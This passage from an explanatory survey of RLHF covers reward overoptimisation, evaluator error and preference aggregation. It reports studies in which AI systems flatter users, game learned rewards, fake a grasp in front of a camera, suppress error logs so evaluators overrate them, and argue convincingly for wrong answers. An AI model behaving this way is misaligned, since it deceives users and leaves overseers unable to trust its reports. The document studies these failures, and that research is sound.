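The damage depends on where the error is. If the reward model had underrated the flashy answer, optimisation would have made that answer even rarer. Wahi points out that a proxy whose scores are all wrong by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly.

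### Measuring the rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues observed this pattern in human ratings. They trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had evaluators compare their summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the starting model, evaluators' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

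Tracing the curve precisely would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold standard.

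They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where each method has its own constants $a$ and $b$. The first term is the gain that the policy would make if the proxy stayed equally useful at every distance, and the term with $b$ bends the curve downwards. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The second peak is very sensitive to $b$. Raising $a/b$ from 3 to 3.5 moves it from a KL divergence of about 55 to one of about 148.

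Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

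Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

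Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality. This kind of error lowers $a$ but can never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

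This experiment measures only the gap between two reward models, not any gap between people's judgements and what they really want. Both reward models also came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes that the experiment cannot detect.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not prevent overoptimisation.

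### What the 2026 results revise

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

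The reasoning treats each answer's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, and the most a policy can do with that information is pick the best one. The best of $n$ draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with $n$. Allowing more divergence than the data support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL limit by only about 2.3.

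Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A formula with $\log M$ in place of its square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They have not tested the rule with human comparisons or by training a policy.

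Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the square root of the KL divergence with an exact result. For the best policy $\pi$ under a KL penalty, the gain in the reward being optimised is

$$\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

In the example with three answers, the two divergences at β = 0.1 are 3.30 and 1.77. Multiplying their sum by 0.1 gives 0.51, which is the rise in the proxy from 0.75 to 1.26. The square-root rule is exact only in special cases, such as normally distributed rewards.

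The same analysis shows why a weak penalty is so dangerous. If the proxy overrates an answer by $e$, this multiplies the answer's weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$. The flashy answer is overrated by 1.4, which multiplies its weight by about 270 at β = 0.25 and by about 1.2 million at β = 0.1.

Before training, developers can use the starting model's answers to estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from that model. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 answers per prompt at the highest divergences, which would be impractical in a chatbot.

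Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. They call this part "rent", a term borrowed from economics. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies from both families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was rent. However, the gold reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, and never ended more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this plateau to their KL penalty, which most of Gao and colleagues' runs did not use.

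A flat average can hide a serious change in behaviour. When asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97–100% of cases, compared with 83–95% before training. The Llama proxy instead rewarded answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer without giving one, and left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10–21% before training.

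### Keeping the policy close, or stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point. At the same distance from that point, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward over those trained without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

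The penalty also measures the policy's distance from its starting point, which is an imperfect guide to risk. Wahi notes that a policy can move far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, while a small move may be enough to exploit a nearby error.

If the penalty mainly slows optimisation, developers could instead stop training at the peak, but they need a measure other than the proxy to find it. Ye and Benton had the expert score their policy every 50 to 100 steps and stopped training when the score began to fall. In story writing, this achieved only 8% of the improvement possible with the expert's own scores, and in planning AI safety experiments it achieved 39%. The peak came at different times even in runs with identical data, so developers could not use one run to decide when to stop the next. Stopping late did damage that was hard to reverse. Stopping on time preserves the gains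 made so far but does not improve the reward model.

### When large errors are too common for a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

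Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by $x$, and training raises that answer's probability to $10/x$. The average proxy reward then rises by about 10, however large $x$ is. The KL divergence depends on the answer's starting probability. The table compares starting probabilities of $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed) and $x^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed).

| Overrated by | New probability | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
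|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.02 |

With a light tail, more extreme errors are so much rarer that exploiting them always requires about the same divergence. With a heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the policy's average reward rises by 10 while 99.9% of its answers stay the same, so its true quality hardly changes. Raising the penalty rate β cannot prevent this, because exploiting an even larger error would reduce the divergence further.

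The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the results mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model overrated. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also rules out the extreme case.

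For light-tailed errors, the researchers prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that real errors are independent. In the example with three answers, the reward is wrong only for the worst answer, and quality falls even though every reward is small.

### Combining reward models

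An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average, their minimum or some other cautious combination. If a second model gave the flashy answer its true score of 0.1, the average would be 0.8, and the good answer would come first again. If the second model also gave it 1.5, the flashy answer would still come first.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that a policy trained on the average of $n$ reward models approaches the policy for the average of all such models as $n$ grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones, which are common because developers often build reward models from the same language model. The paper cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it.

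Combining proxies from different model families does not guarantee an improvement either. Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen proxy and one from a proxy of another family. AI judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training on a single proxy. Its answers also grew to an average of 728 tokens. A length penalty corrected this growth but lowered the preference rate slightly, to 60.4%.

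Too much caution can also limit a policy's performance. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered a range of rewards close to the learned one. Training for the best result under the worst reward in that range reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Their own method reached 1.43. It limits regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each possible reward. In practice, it gives a bonus to answers that score well but that the policy rarely writes, which discourages the policy from concentrating on one answer.

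### Fresh judgements during training

As the Atari experiments showed, comparisons of the current policy's behaviour can close loopholes that a frozen reward model leaves open. Moderate optimisation makes those loopholes easier to find. In the example with three answers, a sample of 100 answers from the starting policy would have an 18% chance of including the flashy answer. At β = 0.25, the chance would be 96%, and true quality would still be near its peak.

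Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by

$$b\,d \ln k$$

Four stages therefore add about $1.39\,b\,d$. This prediction depends on $a$ and $b$ staying the same at every stage and on the distances adding up. The gain comes from reducing extrapolation, but fresh labels do not recover the part of the proxy gain that goes to random noise.

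Developers can also check some answers directly during training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy with the gold reward for a random sample of answers and penalised the policy for any that the proxy had greatly overrated. They made the penalties heavier when checks were less frequent. Checking 2% of answers barely raised the win rate, from 66.6% without checks to 67.2%. Checking 20% with light penalties raised it to 71.4%. The researchers think that rare, heavy penalties made training noisy because a few answers dominated each update. In a chatbot, each check would need a reliable judgement, and 20% of all training answers is far more than people could read.

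### Feedback in words

A written critique can include the reasons an answer is poor, which a score or comparison leaves out. Ye and Benton tested this with a strong AI model in place of the human expert. It wrote a detailed assessment of each answer and then scored it. A weaker model learned to reproduce the assessments and supplied the rewards during training, with fresh assessments at regular intervals.

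In story writing, this used a third as many expert assessments to match the results of training directly on the expert's scores. With up to 20 times fewer assessments, it achieved about 80% of those results. For the research plans, it matched the expert's scores with a tenth as many assessments. A reward model that learned only the expert's scores began to fail within 200 steps after every update, even though it had as much data as the most successful version.

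The two reward models also differed in that one wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly, so some of the benefit may have come from the reasoning instead of the richer feedback. Putting the expert's advice in the reward model's instructions without retraining it was much less effective and never exceeded about 35% in story writing. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice on two tasks. A human expert would take much longer to write thousands of assessments.

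### Why a true win signal is different

In the formula $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, weakening the penalty never lowers the average of the reward being optimised. As $1/\beta$ increases, that average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, and a variance cannot be negative. The proxy therefore keeps rising during overoptimisation. If the reward is the true quality, quality keeps rising for the same reason. In the example with three answers, optimising true quality would give an average of 0.83 at β = 0.25 and 0.89 at β = 0.1, approaching the maximum of 0.9.

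If the goal in Go is to win and the reward correctly records wins, a policy that wins more often against a given opponent cannot be doing worse at that goal. Training can still become unstable, or produce a player that beats one opponent and loses to others, but no error in the reward makes stronger optimisation harmful.

AlphaGo Zero's forecast of who would win was also learned and could be wrong, so its search could favour positions that the forecast overrated. But every game played to the end produced a true result, which corrected the forecast with almost no extra work. A chatbot's reward model is corrected only when somebody provides new judgements.

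Optimising a shaped score harder can reduce performance on the goal if the score rewards something else, as can happen with a learned reward. This is true even though a program computes the shaped score exactly.

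## Evaluators who err, cannot see enough, or disagree

A learned reward often fails on behaviour that nobody has judged. But even a reward model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would reproduce the faults in those choices. Evaluators make mistakes, may not see everything that matters, and want different things. The code that scores Pong avoids these problems because it reads the ball's position directly and applies one rule to both players.

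### How often evaluators agree

The usual check on evaluators is to give two people the same comparison and see how often they pick the same answer. Guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the evaluators who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed about 77% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF comparisons, found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and the company's researchers.

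If every disagreement were a random mistake, more votes would solve the problem. Two evaluators who are each right with probability $p$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$, and a majority of five such evaluators would be right about 97% of the time. But the calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Adding evaluators averages out random errors but makes shared ones more likely to decide the vote. If each evaluator has a 55% chance of preferring a flattering answer to an accurate one, a majority of 101 evaluators will prefer the flattering answer about 84% of the time.

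### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Evaluators share some biases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list formatting and an authoritative tone among the traits that consistently won approval in training data. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. They also cite a model that learned to write longer and worse answers after training on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

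The most studied bias is towards answers that agree with the user. Researchers call an AI system *sycophantic* if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When asked whether they were sure of a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

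To find out whether human judgements encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer evaluators chose, and it was correct for 71% of new pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

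Researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their choices. They could not look anything up, and some could not tell which answer was true. The test was deliberately difficult, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the most highly rated of 4,096 attempts.

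Agreement isn't always a fault, since a user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on pairs of answers; and Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the rejected answer did. The last column gives the difference for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid.

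| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed bad moral claims. The datasets differ in their users, prompts and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of this difference.

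### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Even a weak preference in the data for agreeing with users can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose evaluators prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the endorsing answer's reward is then 0.2 higher. If the starting model endorses the mistake 30% of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty does so 76% of the time at β = 0.1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.05. If evaluators instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 would endorse the mistake only 5% of the time.

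Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that weak optimisation increases sycophancy if the starting model's answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it. The shift is small if the starting model nearly always gives the same verdict, because there is then little probability to move from one verdict to the other.

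They also measured how often the condition holds. For each factual question where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so earlier training must have contributed.

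A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would return the rate to 30%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. They did not train a model with it. The penalty requires a program that can recognise a user's mistake and an answer that endorses it, and a policy may learn to exploit that program's errors.

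### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is the company's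 own account, and it does not measure how much each change contributed.

The checks before release had relied partly on the same kind of judgement. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

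People's immediate ratings of sycophantic answers are a poor guide to the answers' effects on them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or other harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on their ratings would therefore have favoured the model that did them more harm.

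### Better evaluators and clearer instructions

Developers can train and supervise evaluators closely, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Their evaluators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Supervision of this kind probably can't achieve more, because it teaches evaluators to apply the researchers' standard but doesn't correct any mistakes in that standard.

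Another option is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, since users who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. They have not tested this, and the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment show that independent judges can also be misled.

A small change to the reward model's input can also help. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers then produced more truthful results than it did without the request. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the ordinary reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers could have reduced this to about 25%.

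### A hand in front of the camera

Even a careful and unbiased evaluator can be wrong about something out of sight. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. The evaluators watched through a single camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to help people judge depth, which solved the problem in that case.

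A real grasp and a false one produced nearly the same picture, so evaluators gave them the same rating. The false grasp was easier to learn, and learning it required no plan to deceive anyone.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem formally. The policy produces a trajectory $\tau$ with a true return $G(\tau)$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a video or a log. The evaluator then forms a belief $B$ about which trajectories could have produced it, and judges by the average return under that belief:

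$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to the usual constant, and trains the policy to maximise it.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. To use simpler numbers than theirs, suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and evaluators who see an empty log believe there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation.

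| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluators infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | A success message | 6 | 6 |
| It failed, with errors visible | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| It failed, with errors hidden | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
| The agent skipped it | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

An attempt with visible errors has an average return of 1, and the evaluators judge it correctly. An attempt with hidden errors has a true average of 0.5, but the evaluators estimate it at 2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. The agent would stop only if the evaluators thought an empty log had a more than 80% chance of concealing a failure. Once the agent hides every error, an empty log always means failure, but the evaluators do not know the policy and still believe the log could mean success.

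Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better because people overestimate it more. Evaluators who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up some true return to keep people from underestimating it. If evaluators assume that a quiet log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing the past week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

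Their main theorem covers cases where a given situation always produces the same observation. In these cases, a policy that is best according to $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that is not best according to $G_{\text{obs}}$. The same applies to DPO, because it learns from the same comparisons.

### Accounting for what people can see

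If developers knew what evaluators believe on seeing each observation, they could include those beliefs in the formula that predicts the evaluators' choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators on four versions of the software examples. Ordinary RLHF led to a wrong action in all four. The corrected method led to the best action in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

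The method has two serious limits. First, it relies on assumptions about what the evaluator believes, and nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs about everything a computer might be doing. The paper proves that small errors in these assumptions cause only small errors in the learned return when the comparisons contain enough information. Second, the comparisons often don't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't show whether people would mind the suppression, even with unlimited data from a single, perfectly consistent evaluator.

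Giving evaluators more to look at, as the white lines did, is more direct. Developers could combine many cheap judgements of partial records with a few expensive judgements of complete ones. Evaluators could also ask the policy what it did, but they would need a way to know whether its answers were true, which Lang and colleagues note is an unsolved problem.

### Wrong answers that people came to believe

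In language tasks, the evaluator can often see everything in principle but has no time to read it. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on rewards that imitate such judgements. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- *Questions about long stories.* The model chose between two answers to a question from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The stories average about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
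- *Programming problems.* The model wrote a program, and ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

For the stories, one reward model learned from judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The programs had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different students' verdicts. The students' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

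After the models were trained, people's approval rate for their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. The table shows how often people misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
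| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. Evaluators were misled despite financial incentives and effort. Story readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and used the full three minutes whether they were judging the model before or after its training. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

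### A replication that reversed the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could not identify correct answers. Since the policy could rarely find those answers either, it could learn little except how to write persuasively.

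They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer Llama model, and complete stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or other details as well as on the missing text.

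Wen's team responded that it had chosen the restrictions to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This setup is reasonable to study, but it provides much poorer judgement than the published paper suggests. The replication covers one of the three settings and does not repeat the tests with people. Its researchers found a milder version of the issue in the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

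The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after it trains on a weak imitation of their judgement, but not how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that systems trained on users' ratings have already done so. Their own result also supports giving the judge more information, because training with a reward model that could read the story produced a more accurate policy.

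### AI assistance for evaluators

If people have too little time or skill to find a mistake, another AI system might point it out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The human judges could not read the story, but a program marked which quotations came from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

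A simpler way to help evaluators is to show them a model's critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic that found more programming errors than paid human reviewers. The critic also reported errors that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone.

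These experiments measured how well people judged particular answers, not whether a policy trained on the assisted judgements would learn to fool the person and the assistant together. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested assistance on subtle, misleading errors. Their attempt at automatic detection shows why such tests matter. A method that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from their RLHF experiment.

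### Three consistent people and no common ranking

Suppose now that evaluators see everything and make no mistakes. They may still disagree, and a reward model for all of them has to combine their preferences. In Go, both players accept the same rules about who has won. Three users of a chatbot may sincerely rank three answers in these orders:

| Evaluator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
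| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three evaluators compare answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each evaluator makes all three comparisons, every answer wins three times and loses three times. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each comparison. Three evaluators who had no preference and tossed a coin each time would, on average, produce the same rewards. The rewards therefore don't show whether the evaluators were indifferent or disagreed, and they give reinforcement learning no basis for favouring any answer.

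Most disagreements still produce a ranking, but it may not be the one a majority would choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning combines people's views much like a *Borda count*, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. An option's score therefore depends on how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

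Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But B has the highest average Borda score, at 1.4, compared with 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison also puts B first, with a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. It predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A.

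B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But developers rarely choose this voting rule deliberately, and the result depends on which answers are in the data. Without C, the same people's choices would give A the higher reward. The disagreement may also come from the instructions. Evaluators picked the more helpful answer in one part of HH-RLHF and the more harmful one in the other, where the dataset marks the answer they didn't pick as preferred. A reward model trained on both parts has no record of which question each person was answering.

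Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that the evaluators disagreed or applied different standards. In their tests, choosing answers by the low end of the range made a chatbot less likely to comply with harmful requests. But the range does not show who holds which view, and choosing by its low end gives extra weight to whoever objects most strongly.

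### Choosing a rule for combining preferences

Economists and political theorists have studied such problems for centuries under the name of social choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use this work to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their replies. The von Neumann winner is one way to combine them. For the three evaluators in the cycle, it would produce each answer a third of the time, which treats the evaluators equally but gives each of them their last choice as often as their first.

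In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined the Bradley–Terry model as a voting rule, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under this assumption, the fitted reward can rank B above A even if every evaluator prefers A to B. They designed other rules that respect unanimous preferences, but these results are theoretical, and a chatbot has far too many possible answers for anyone to rank them all.

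Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, any method of combining individual rankings into a common one violates at least one of a few modest conditions. The Borda count, for example, violates the condition that the common order of A and B should not depend on how people rank C.

Developers can also reduce disagreement by giving all evaluators the same written standard. Lang and colleagues use such standards to justify modelling the evaluators as a single person. A shared standard makes the labels more consistent, but somebody has to decide what it says, and the evaluators' own preferences count for less.

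### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

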